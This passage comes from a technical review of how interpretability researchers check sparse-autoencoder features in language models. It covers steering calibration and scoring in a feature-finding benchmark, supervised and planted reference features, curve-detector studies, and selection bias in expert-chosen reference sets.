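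Ronge and colleagues found similar sensitivity in other features of a Llama model. When they steered with a tennis feature, the model continued "My favorite sport is" with soccer and basketball at a strength of 1, and wrote about tennis only at 2. Steering with a feature for coffee's effects on health changed the model's stated favourite drink to coffee at a strength of 5, but at 6 the model named hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. These are single continuations, so chance may explain some of the unexpected answers. But an expert who had tried the tennis feature only at a strength of 1 would have rejected it.

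Calibration therefore has to measure the effect of steering as well as the damage it does. In Anthropic's 2024 study of social bias, as Ronge and colleagues describe it, steering with 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 barely lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. They object that a feature with no effect would also pass such a test.

### The benchmark's protocol

For a feature that an AI agent submits, Tan and colleagues choose a scale and then test it as follows:

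1. **Scale grid.** They take the scale of the task's Expert feature and try 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times that value. For Portuguese, this gives 80, 120, 160, 200 and 240.
2. **Calibration prompts.** At each scale, the model answers five prompts that are not part of the final test.
3. **Filter for degeneration.** A scale stays in the running only if at least 90% of its answers pass an automatic check for coherence and repetition. With five prompts, that means all of them. If no scale passes, they try four smaller ones, from 1/16 to 3/8 of the Expert's scale.
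4. **Choice of scale.** Among the scales that pass, they choose the one whose answers most often contain keywords for the concept. If there is still a tie after comparing the average keyword score, the smaller scale wins.
5. **Test answers.** The model answers 20 new instructions three times each: without steering, with the feature, and with a random direction of the same length at the same scale.
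6. **Grading.** GPT-4o receives the three answers in shuffled order, labelled A, B and C, without being told which is which. It rates each from 0 to 4 for relevance to the concept and from 0 to 4 for task preservation, meaning how well it carries out the original instruction. It also flags degeneration. A second pass repeats the grading in a new order, and the two ratings are averaged.

When a feature never produces a keyword, the tie-break in step 4 selects the weakest eligible scale. This is probably why the final test used a scale of 80 for Portuguese feature 68458, which had no effect on the language of the answers.

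Expert features skip the first four steps and use a scale fixed in advance, between 45 and 240 depending on the task. For cats, both the feature and the scale come from a steering preset on Neuronpedia, a published setting that pairs a feature with a strength. Tan and colleagues cite the preset but don't explain who chose it, what alternatives that person considered, or how the strength was set. For the other 19 tasks they used "established task calibration scales", again without describing the calibration. If somebody chose the cat preset because it steered well, its good steering in the benchmark is not independent confirmation.

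### The Steering score

The benchmark turns the relevance ratings into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{Steering} = \frac{100}{4} \times \max(0,\; T_f - C), \qquad C = \max(T_{\text{base}},\, T_{\text{random}})$$

Here $T_f$ is the average relevance of the answers steered with the feature, $T_{\text{base}}$ that of the unsteered answers, and $T_{\text{random}}$ that of the answers steered with the random direction. Suppose these averages are 3.0, 0.2 and 0.6. The random direction is the stronger control, so *C* is 0.6 and the score is 100 × (3.0 − 0.6) / 4 = 60. If the feature does no better than the stronger control, it scores 0.

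The unsteered answers show how much of the concept the prompts bring out by themselves, and the random direction shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. In the 13 tasks for which Tan and colleagues report these ratings, every control answer got a relevance of zero, so the controls subtracted nothing from the score. The score for these tasks is therefore the average relevance multiplied by 25. Steering in a random direction is very unlikely to make a model write Portuguese or weather forecasts, so this control is easy to beat. Steering equally hard with a related feature from the same dictionary would test more strictly whether the effect is specific to the chosen feature.

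Shuffling the answers protects against a preference for whichever comes first. It does less to hide which answer was steered, since a single Portuguese answer between two English ones is easy to pick out.

The score also leaves out task preservation and degeneration. Feature 84434, for real estate listings, scored 94.4 even though GPT-4o flagged 52.5% of its answers as degenerate. If each calibration answer had the same chance of failing, five in a row would pass only about 2.4% of the time (0.475⁵), so the automatic check is probably more lenient than GPT-4o. The 64-token limit for this task may also explain part of the gap, since it is short for many of the test instructions and GPT-4o was told to count "unusably truncated output" as degenerate.

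GPT-4o was supposed to rate relevance and task preservation independently, but the Portuguese results suggest that it did not. When Gemma was steered with feature 68458 and asked to introduce itself in two sentences, it wrote in English that it was an AI assistant from Google DeepMind that could help with questions. The grammar was slightly off, but the answer was clearly a self-introduction. GPT-4o correctly gave it 0 for relevance, but also gave it 0 for task preservation, a score meant for answers that ignore the task. For feature 49607, which does make Gemma write Portuguese, the two ratings were identical on 19 of the 20 instructions. GPT-4o may have lowered the task preservation rating when an answer lacked the concept, or lowered both ratings when an answer was broken. In either case, the preservation ratings are weaker evidence than they would be if the two scales were independent.

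### Why activation does not predict steering

The Expert feature for real estate listings separates the benchmark's test texts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its Steering score is only 39.4. Another feature from the same dictionary, 17219, has a lower AUROC of 0.917 but a Steering score of 90.0. The Expert's fixed scale may partly explain its low Steering score. Answers steered with the Expert feature averaged only 0.5 out of 4 for task preservation, which could mean that the steering was too strong. Averaged over all 20 tasks, the Expert features also score much higher for selectivity (98.92 out of 100) than for steering (57.75).

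Arad and colleagues explain such gaps by distinguishing input features, which track what the model has just read, from output features, which promote what it writes next. They identify output features with an output score, which they calculate in four steps:

1. They multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into predictions, and keep the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. This needs no input text.
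2. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and record its predictions for the next token.
3. They repeat this while steering strongly with the feature.
4. In each case they take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with its rank *r* and its probability *p*, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it.

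A score near 1 means steering makes one of these tokens almost certain to come next. The hair feature described earlier, which fired on nothing relevant but steered fluently, scores 0.81, while the feature for "primary", which fired reliably but steered badly, scores 0.000005.

Arad and colleagues then generated texts of up to 20 tokens and counted how many of the promoted tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random did not produce a similar increase. Some of the increase occurs because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens. A separate test avoids this overlap by having a language model grade whole answers for concept, fluency and instruction-following. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the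 average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 out of 2.

The output score takes little compute, so an expert can use it to order a shortlist before any long generation, though it suits some concepts better than others. Output scores were usually near zero in the first half of the model, which includes both of the benchmark's layers, 9 and 20 of 42. Yet the Portuguese feature at layer 9 steers very well. The score probably misses this because writing in Portuguese changes nearly every word of an answer, which a list of 20 tokens can't capture. A low score is therefore a reason to test a candidate carefully, but not to drop it.

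The gap also appears when researchers compare whole SAEs. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 90 SAEs by how interpretable their features are and by how well they steer. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a coefficient of about 0.298 (1 would be perfect agreement).

The steering scale a feature needs may depend partly on its position among the other directions in the dictionary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied features linked to refusing harmful requests. For each feature, they found the smallest tested scale that raised the share of refusals by ten percentage points. They also measured crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and the 50 nearest directions in the dictionary. More crowded features tended to need smaller scales. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the rank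 correlation between crowding and the required scale was −0.546 across 73 features.

This result helps order candidates, but it can't replace calibration. Crowding explained almost none of the variation in the scale itself. The correlation was also weaker in a Llama model, between −0.16 and −0.27, and it was undetectable in the deepest layer tested in a smaller Gemma model. The study covers only refusal, and its keyword check missed over 40% of actual refusals.

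Khan and colleagues propose that some features steer easily partly because of their neighbours. Pushing the model's state along one direction also moves it along every similar direction. In their data, the neighbours of features that steered easily were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. A candidate for a reference set may therefore steer well partly because it pushes related features along with it, and an expert who credits the whole effect to that one feature would overstate its role.

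### Steering that succeeds for the wrong reason

A steered answer can contain the concept without showing that the feature represents it. One example is feature 53882, which the agent GLM-5.2 chose for clinical symptoms. When asked to introduce itself in two sentences, unsteered Gemma answers that it is an AI assistant. When steered with this feature at a scale of 180, it begins, "I am a 32-year-old male presenting with a history of hypertension". It then switches to "he", describes two months of worsening breathlessness, and starts a list of key findings that is cut off by the length limit.

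The steered answer is relevant by the benchmark's criteria, since it describes a patient's complaint and how long it has lasted. But the feature's response to the symptom-free patient history suggested that it probably represents the way doctors write about patients. Steering with such a feature would also produce symptoms, because doctors' notes usually contain them. The symptom-free history is therefore needed to tell whether the feature represents symptoms or doctors' writing style, which the relevance rating can't show. An expert needs both kinds of test, and should keep a record of any hard negative a candidate failed, even when the steering looks convincing.

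Subtracting a feature's direction can expose a different kind of mistake. Ronge and colleagues subtracted the direction of a feature automatically labelled "references to coffee" while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model used words such as "casket". The feature responds to the letters "coff", which adding its direction on a prompt about drinks might never have revealed. The benchmark only adds directions, so it has no equivalent check.

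A deeper objection is that steering might work through a direction the model doesn't normally use. The small network described earlier, which turns an input *x* into the state (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, shows how such a direction could pass both halves of the curation. Suppose the candidate is (1, 1, 0). Its reading rises with *x* because it includes the first number, so it would pass an activation test. Adding α times this direction changes the state to (*x* + α, α, *x*). This raises the output from *x* to *x* + 2α because the candidate includes the second number, so it would pass a steering test as well. But on real inputs the second number is always 0, so the output depends only on the third, which the candidate doesn't include.

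*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates the same problem in a real model, GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives away a bottle of milk, the answer is Mary. The model keeps track of which name came first. To find a single direction that carries this information, the researchers trained one so that copying its value from a sentence with the names swapped would shift the model towards the wrong name. They did this both inside a feed-forward layer, one of the blocks that compute updates to the model's state, and in the state itself. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the preference has disappeared on average, and above that it has reversed.

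| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer: all of its internal values | −8% |
| Feed-forward layer: the trained direction | 46.7% |
| Feed-forward layer: only the part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| Model's state: all of it | 123.6% |
| Model's state: the trained direction | 140.7% |
| Model's state: only the causally connected part of that direction | 127.5% |

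In the feed-forward layer, replacing everything slightly strengthened the correct preference, while replacing one direction nearly halved it. If the layer passed on the order of the names, replacing all of it should have weakened the preference too. In the third row, most of the single direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed a part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output. That part supplied the difference between the two sentences, and the replacement carried this difference into a normally inactive part that can influence the output.

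One reply to this argument is that "inactive" depends on how we describe the network. The researchers show this in their own small example, where rotating the network's three internal numbers makes the supposedly false direction take the role of the genuine one. So in that network, no fact settles which of the two is real. They answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix values from separate parts of the model, such as a feed-forward layer and the state it writes to. This is a good answer for GPT-2, but it means the small network illustrates the mathematics and proves nothing about real models.

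One could also say that the layer does represent the order of the names, in two directions whose effects normally cancel. The researchers accept that this is mathematically equivalent to their own description, but they find it implausible because, by their analysis, nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model would then contain such a pair. This is a judgement about what models are likely to learn, and someone who expects models to contain many redundant signals could reasonably disagree.

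For a reference set, the most useful reply is that the risk of a false match depends on where the direction is. Three quarters of the directions inside GPT-2's feed-forward layer can't affect the layer's output, so many directions there could contribute to a false match. The researchers argue that the model's state is less prone to this problem, and the last two rows of the table support them, since the connected part alone kept most of the effect. The SAEs in SAEScientist-Bench work on the model's state, so its Expert features are at less risk. But the experiments in the table only exchanged values that the model produces on real sentences. Steering at a scale of 160 pushes the state much further, and could activate an unused direction there too.

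## Checking an expert's choice against supervised and planted features

An expert who picks a feature by its activations and confirms it by steering has tested it only on the texts and prompts they used. An independent check needs a reference that nobody picked from a dictionary. To get one, researchers can compute a direction from labelled sentences, build artificial data around directions they fix in advance, or study a few units of one network for months. On narrow tasks, a computed direction can replace the expert's feature.

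### Supervised directions for the indirect-object task

Researchers compute supervised directions from labels. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) computed them for indirect-object identification, the name-completion task described above. In their example, GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

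They chose this task because earlier researchers had traced how the model solves it. The model uses 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. This account suggests three labels for every sentence: IO, the receiver's name (Mary); S, the repeated name (John); and Pos, whether the receiver's name comes first or second. The sentences come from templates, so a program can assign the labels.

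Each value of each label gets its own direction. If *a* is the output of one attention head, the direction for Mary as receiver is

$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{IO = Mary}) - \text{mean}(a)$$

Suppose the output had only two numbers, averaging (2, 1) over all sentences and (5, 1) over those in which Mary is the receiver. The direction would be (3, 0). The researchers averaged over 20,000 sentences and then approximated each output as the overall mean plus three directions:

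$$\hat a = \text{mean}(a) + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

Together, these directions form a supervised feature dictionary. Simple averages work here because the labels vary independently. If the name Mary usually appeared with John, the direction for Mary would contain some of the direction for John. In such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the directions together by regression.

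The labels are a hypothesis about the model and can be wrong. Labelling the first, second and third name in the sentence approximated the model's behaviour poorly, even though it seems just as natural a choice.

### Testing approximation, control and interpretability

Both tests of approximation use the model's preference for the right name, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong name. The average preference is about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1. To test sufficiency, the researchers replace the heads' outputs with the approximations $\hat a$ and measure how much of the preference remains. If the average falls to 3.0, the score is 3.0 / 3.3 = 0.91.

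For necessity, they keep only what the approximation missed, $a - \hat a$, and add the overall mean. If the three directions capture everything relevant, the model should now do as badly as it does with the mean alone. With *L* for the average preference in each condition,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L_{\text{leftover}} - L_{\text{mean}}|}{|L_{\text{normal}} - L_{\text{mean}}|}$$

If the preference is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the mean alone and 0.6 with the leftovers, the score is 1 − (0.6 − 0.3) / (3.3 − 0.3) = 0.9.

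To test control, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) subtract the direction for Mary and add the one for Mike. For comparison, they run the model on the sentence with Mike in it and copy the outputs of the same heads into the original run. Edit accuracy is the share of sentences on which the edit and this real swap lead to the same next word. In the first version of the paper, they report edit accuracy above 80% at every group of heads they tested for IO and Pos. For S, the unedited model often gave the same next word as the real swap too, so the test is weak evidence about that label.

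This test of control is stricter than steering in SAEScientist-Bench, because the real swap supplies a known target and a natural size of change.

Each supervised direction has a meaning by definition, so a harder test is whether the model itself uses these directions. How much an attention head reads from an earlier word depends on the product of a "query" from the current word and a "key" from the earlier one, and both can be split into supervised directions. Most pairs of directions contributed almost nothing to the result. The pairs that mattered were largely those that the earlier account of the task predicted. Unexpectedly, a head thought to suppress only the repeated name also suppressed the receiver's, and so relied on the order of the names to tell them apart.

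### How close SAEs come to the supervised directions

An SAE has no feature marked "Mary", so Makelov and colleagues used a search to choose the features for each edit. The search removes and adds a limited number of features to bring the original output as close as possible to the output from the sentence about Mike. A limit of two changes matches the supervised edit, which removes one direction and adds another.

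They also measure how much of the approximation each edit removes. Without this measurement, an SAE with a separate feature for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and order would pass by exchanging a single feature, even though that exchange replaces the whole approximation.

In the 2024 version, the SAEs did poorly. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO, but they needed more changes than the supervised directions. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes, and they controlled the model about as well as SAEs trained on the task but forced to use random directions.

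SAEs did better in the 2025 version, because the researchers improved the training and tried two newer designs, the gated SAE and the top-k SAE. A top-k SAE keeps a fixed number of its strongest features for each input, here three to match the three labels. With only two changes per edit, both designs came close to the supervised directions, and top-k did best. So much of the earlier failure came from how those particular SAEs were built and trained.

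The SAEs did worse when the researchers had to choose features by how closely their activations matched a named concept than when the search could choose freely. An expert who selects features by activation is similarly restricted.

The improved results also come from SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, whereas an expert normally chooses features from an SAE trained on general data. Makelov and colleagues tried top-k SAEs with general training data in a small language model trained on children's stories. A child in the prompt loves one kind of animal and one sport, and the model must recall them after the word "both". After a supervised edit of the animal, the model ranked the new animal above the five alternatives in 73% of cases, compared with 77.1% after a real swap. Changing up to eight SAE features did not match the supervised edit.

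### SAGE: finding the places to test automatically

Few tasks have been mapped as thoroughly as this one. SAGE, the method of Venhoff and colleagues, replaces the earlier manual work with an automatic search:

1. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one label and estimate, for each connection between attention heads, how much the model's preference would change if that connection carried the other prompt's value. Testing every connection separately would be slow, so they multiply the change in value by the preference's sensitivity to it. If a value would rise by 4 and the preference rises by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is 2.
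2. They average the estimates over 250 pairs, take the strongest connections, and check by actual replacement that these matter.
3. At those places they compute supervised directions from 10,000 prompts. Unlike Makelov and colleagues, they let the strength of each direction vary, since not every concept is simply present or absent.
4. They compare the directions with existing SAEs, using the tests of approximation and control described above.

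On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the supervised directions scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of edits succeeded. Venhoff and colleagues then tested a task in which the model continues a repeated pattern, using GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B. The scores stayed above 0.9, and over 80% of edits succeeded.

The SAEs again fell short. With the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, changing two features produced the right word in 25% of cases when the dictionary had about 65,000 features and in around 5% when it had about 16,000, for the group of connections where edits mattered most. Changing 16 features produced it in 40–50% of cases.

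The test method may cause part of this shortfall. The SAEs were trained on the model's full internal state, but the test applies them to the output of single attention heads. Venhoff and colleagues do this by selecting the active features that point in a similar direction to the head's output and refitting their strengths. This conversion could lose information that an SAE would keep in normal use.

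SAGE still needs a person to decide which labels matter and to write prompts in which those labels can vary. Its search also depends on the estimate in step 1, which assumes that the preference changes in proportion to the value. It was tested on a two-billion-parameter model completing patterns, which is very different from a large model writing freely.

### Planted features: SynthSAEBench

Supervised directions may still differ from the ones a model uses. Planted features remove this doubt because researchers fix them in advance. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks uses the synthetic model from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 feature directions but only 768 numbers per state, so the directions must overlap. About 34 features are active at a time. The most common are active in up to 40% of states, and the rarest in about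 0.05%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added two kinds of structure that real concepts probably have. The first is hierarchy, with 10,880 of the features arranged in 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, so "golden retriever" would require "dog", and "dog" would require "animal". Two children of the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", can't be active together. The second is correlation, meaning that some features tend to occur together even when neither is the other's parent.

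They recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 features, fewer than the model contains, because they expect SAEs for real language models to also have fewer features than the models themselves. Two scores measure how well an SAE has recovered the planted features.

**Matching directions.** The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It pairs each SAE direction with a different planted one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity (ignoring sign), and averages their similarities. Suppose the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best pairing gives similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the MCC is 0.9. If the SAE had learned (1, 0) twice, both copies would match the first planted direction perfectly, but only one could be paired with it. The other would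 be paired with (0, 1), which gives a similarity of 0, so the MCC would be 0.5.

**Agreement in firing.** The F1 score checks whether an SAE feature is active at the same times as the planted feature whose direction it matches best. Suppose the planted feature is active in 10 states and the SAE feature in 8, with 6 in common. Precision, the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct, is 6/8 = 0.75. Recall, the share of the planted feature's activations that it catches, is 6/10 = 0.6. Then

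$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

The score counts any activation above zero as firing, however weak.

The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974, so the SAEs failed to extract all the available information. An artificial SAE in Chanin's audit, built from the planted directions, scores 1 on both measures, so a perfect score is possible even with 4,096 features.

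Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five designs tested but scored poorly on recovering the planted features. These SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, the SAEs reconstructed the states even better but their MCC and F1 fell, so the improvement did not come from recovering the planted features more accurately.

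Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, since the SAEs fail even where every feature is a direction. The experiment does show that these SAEs have weaknesses of their own, but real models may also contain concepts that aren't single directions, which would be a second problem. Nobody knows how many features real models have or how strongly those features overlap.

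The synthetic states have no corresponding text, but researchers could still use them to test the numerical part of curation, such as ranking features by AUROC. This would be a demanding test because the features are hierarchical. A "dog" feature is active in every golden-retriever state, so it separates those states from unrelated ones as well as the golden-retriever feature does. Researchers could distinguish the two features only by including other breeds as hard negatives.

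### Curve detectors: a reference from months of study

Some features are well established because researchers have examined them in unusual detail. The best-known examples are ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classification network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying them for *Curve Detectors*, though they had expected to need only a week. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation.

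For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation, which the researchers call a conservative estimate. Many of the other images contained faint curves that the labels had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real.

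The researchers also drew artificial curves, varying orientation and radius separately. Some raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles with the right orientation activated it less, but the activation grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. This helped rule out the idea that the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation.

Together, the ten neurons covered most orientations but left two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations.

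*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on the same network and repeated the tests with artificial curves. Some SAE features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and one feature that still responded to both curves. With a stronger penalty on activation, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an artefact of the SAE.

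The known neurons gave Gorton something to look for, and the artificial curves let Gorton test the new features without relying on an earlier list. If Gorton had only checked which SAE features matched the ten neurons, the new ones would have looked like errors. An expert's reference set can likewise be weaker evidence about the features it leaves out than about those it includes.

Gorton calls the work a very early report based on examples. The SAE was also trained on only one of this layer's branches, and Gorton later found that many features are spread across several branches, so the SAE may have missed more curve detectors.

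### How the references compare

| Reference | Realism | Cost | Dependence on human concepts | Certainty of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-chosen feature | Real model and varied concepts | Texts and steering tests for every concept | High: the expert words the concept and chooses the texts | A judgement that other experts could dispute |
| Supervised direction | Real model, but mostly template sentences | Labelled prompts and a way to find where the model uses the labels | High, although tests can reject a bad set of labels | Known formula and testable effects, but other directions may work as well |
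| Planted feature | Artificial states without text | 15–20 minutes to train an SAE on one high-end chip | Low for the directions; researchers still choose the hierarchy and frequencies | Exact for the artificial model, none for a real one |
| Long manual study | Real model and real images | Months for ten neurons | High, but artificial images allow systematic checks | Strong for the units studied, weak for what is missing |

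Supervised directions are the most practical addition to a reference set like that of Tan and colleagues. They could help explain why the Expert features scored low on average for steering. If a direction computed from labels steered much better at the same layer, the Expert feature or the dictionary would be the likely cause. If it did no better, the layer or the steering method would be a more likely cause.

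### When an expert's choice and a supervised direction disagree

If an expert's feature and a supervised direction for the same concept have a low cosine similarity, the expert may have chosen badly, or the dictionary may divide up the concept differently. Makelov and colleagues describe two ways a dictionary could do this with names.

In one case, the dictionary has a strong feature for the gender a name usually has and a weaker one for the particular name. If the gender direction is three times as long as the name direction and perpendicular to it, the supervised direction for "Mary" is close to their sum. The "Mary" feature then has a cosine similarity of only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the supervised direction, even though it fires on exactly the right name.

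In the other, every feature stands for a pair of names, and every name belongs to two pairs, so Mary is the sum of two features. If the names in each pair are equally common, each of these features has a precision of only 0.5 for "Mary", and its F1 is 0.67 even with perfect recall. The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained resembled this arrangement more than any other they considered, except that the groups of names varied in size.

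A low similarity is therefore a reason to test whether a few features together can do what the supervised direction does. If no combination can, the dictionary may lack the concept. Makelov and colleagues found such a gap at one attention head that uses both names in the sentence. Across many training settings, their SAEs learned reasonably accurate features for up to 85% of receivers' names but for no more than about 10% of repeated names, although removing either kind of information affected the model about equally. The directions for the repeated names were only slightly shorter than those for the receivers' names, and when the researchers weakened the receivers' directions, the SAEs learned features for more of the repeated names. An expert searching that dictionary would have found little for most repeated names, even though the model used them.

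The supervised direction can also be wrong, because it includes everything that differs on average between the labelled groups. The labels vary independently in the template sentences, but ordinary Portuguese texts also differ from English ones in topics and place names. A direction computed from such texts could represent Portugal as much as the Portuguese language. Using translations of the same sentences would remove most of this difference.

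Researchers can find out which reference is wrong by testing both on the same hard negatives and comparing the effect of each edit with that of a real swap between translated sentences. If only the supervised edit reproduces the effect of the swap, the expert's feature is at best part of what the model uses. If the supervised direction responds to English texts about Portugal and the expert's feature doesn't, researchers need to correct the labelled texts before replacing the feature.

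## Testing the reference set for bias

Supervised directions and planted features can expose a bad expert choice, but researchers can't produce them for every concept. Other checks need only the reference set, some new texts and, in one case, a newly trained dictionary. They test for bias in how experts chose the features and in how a benchmark scores them.

### Reusing the texts that chose the feature

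Tan and colleagues confirmed each Expert feature on 20 texts per task, then used the same texts to score both the Expert features and the agents' features. The Expert features average 98.92 out of 100 for selectivity, a loss of about half a pair out of 96. The best agent, Kimi K3, averages 92.91. Part of this gap may come from the reuse, because the Expert features had already been confirmed on these texts, while the agents did not see them before submitting.

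Choosing the best of several candidates can inflate its score even when the curator is honest. Suppose a curator has five candidates, and each would separate a random set of 20 texts perfectly 30% of the time. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so on the curator's texts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The curator keeps that candidate and reports a perfect score, but it still has only a 30% chance of a perfect score on 20 new texts. The size of this effect in SAEScientist-Bench depends on how many candidates reached the final check and how many failed it, which Tan and colleagues don't report. If only one candidate per concept reached the check and all of them passed, the bias would be small.

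Tan and colleagues disclose the reuse and defend it. They call the Expert features "an objective, fixed reference point rather than an artificially tuned competitor" and say that the measurements behind each one are traceable. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they replaced a reference after seeing the agents' results, or that outsiders couldn't recompute the scores. But it doesn't solve the selection problem, because a fixed and fully documented choice can still suit the curator's texts better than new texts.

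The remedy is to choose with one set of texts and score with another. Splitting the existing 20 texts in half would leave only 4 × 6 = 24 pairs for scoring, so writing new texts is better.

### Fresh texts for Portuguese

Feature 41424, the Expert feature for Portuguese, activates more strongly on two new texts from the agents' own experiments than on any of the benchmark's eight Portuguese sentences. Its activation is 33.67 on GPT-5.6 Sol's 25-word English passage about Portuguese and 45.58 on Claude Opus 4.8's French sentence about Brazil, compared with a maximum of 25.4 on the benchmark sentences.

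The effect on AUROC, the share of pairs that the positive text wins, can be recalculated from the activations that Tan and colleagues published. With the benchmark's 12 controls, 41424 wins all 8 × 12 = 96 pairs. The English passage adds eight pairs and the feature loses every one, so its AUROC falls to

$$\frac{96}{8 \times 13} = 0.923$$

Adding both texts gives 96 / (8 × 14) = 0.857. The table compares this result with those for features 49607 and 27283, which Sol and Opus 4.8 submitted. The first row contains the benchmark's own results, and the other rows are recalculations. A dash means Tan and colleagues give no activation for that feature on the added text.

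| Controls | 41424 (Expert) | 49607 | 27283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's 12 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Plus the English passage | 0.923 | 1.000 | – |
| Plus the French sentence | 0.923 | – | 0.962 |
| Plus both | 0.857 | – | – |

Feature 49607 does not activate on the English passage, so it keeps its perfect score. The Expert feature's selectivity score would drop from 100 to 84.6 with one added text and to 71.4 with two.

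The length of the new texts doesn't seem to explain this. The benchmark's Portuguese sentences have only 7 to 13 words, and a longer text has more chances to contain three strong tokens. But Sol's Portuguese passage about a Sunday morning also has 25 words, and 41424 reached only 20.96 on it. The English passage is a fair control because one of the benchmark's own hard negatives is an English sentence about Portuguese grammar.

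A better objection is that the agents' texts have a selection problem too. Sol wrote the English passage while comparing candidates, then submitted the feature that did well on it. Opus 4.8 did the same with the French sentence. Kimi K3, which submitted 41424 itself, wrote texts on which that feature does very well. It activates at 26.33 on a Portuguese passage about a market, 1.80 on the Spanish translation, 0.71 on a Catalan version and zero on the English one. Each agent's texts favour the feature it chose, just as the benchmark's texts may favour the Expert. A fair comparison needs texts from someone who hasn't seen any of the features' activations.

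The recalculation also covers only one task. A control like the English passage in one task would lower the Expert average over all 20 tasks by about 0.8 points. If the agents' scores stayed the same, it would take such controls in eight tasks to bring the Expert average down to Kimi K3's. The Portuguese result is therefore a reason to test the other 19 features on fresh texts, but it isn't yet enough evidence to dismiss the Expert lead.

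### Provenance and agreement between curators

The benchmark's main results table lists Neuronpedia as the source of the Expert features, but Neuronpedia catalogues features from whole dictionaries, so a feature's page there doesn't show that the site's experts picked or endorsed it. Tan and colleagues trace only the cat feature to a public preset, and they present it as an example without saying how many features came from presets. For the remaining concepts, they refer to "standard expert curation workflows" without saying who the experts were, how many took part or whether they agreed. They link to a code repository and mention retained validation records, but readers should not have to reconstruct such basic information from records.

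A simple way to measure agreement would be to give two curators the same concept wording and have each write their own texts and choose a feature without consulting the other. They would almost never pick the same feature out of 131,072 by luck, so the share of concepts on which they match needs no correction for chance. Where they differ, each can test the other's feature on their own texts to see whether both features are good or one curator made a mistake.

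Disagreement may be common. In one round of the benchmark, the ten agents returned six different features for Portuguese. Some were poor choices that human experts would probably have avoided, so this figure shouldn't replace a test with people.

Research on search engines gives another reason to measure agreement. Researchers rank search systems using human assessors' decisions about which documents are relevant to a query. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, note that relevance depends on the individual assessor. Changing the assessors alters the ranking of systems more than adding thousands of newly judged documents did in the paper's experiment.

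### Experts who scored worse than a tool

Expert choices also don't necessarily score well. For a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to explain 27 features of a small Gemma model. The researchers used Neuronpedia, tested their own prompts and steered the model. Their explanations were compared with those from Delphi, an automatic labelling tool. In a test called detection, a scoring model used each explanation to predict which sentences would activate the feature. The experts' explanations scored 58.0% and Delphi's 85.1%. When three automatic scores were averaged, the experts had the best explanation for only one feature.

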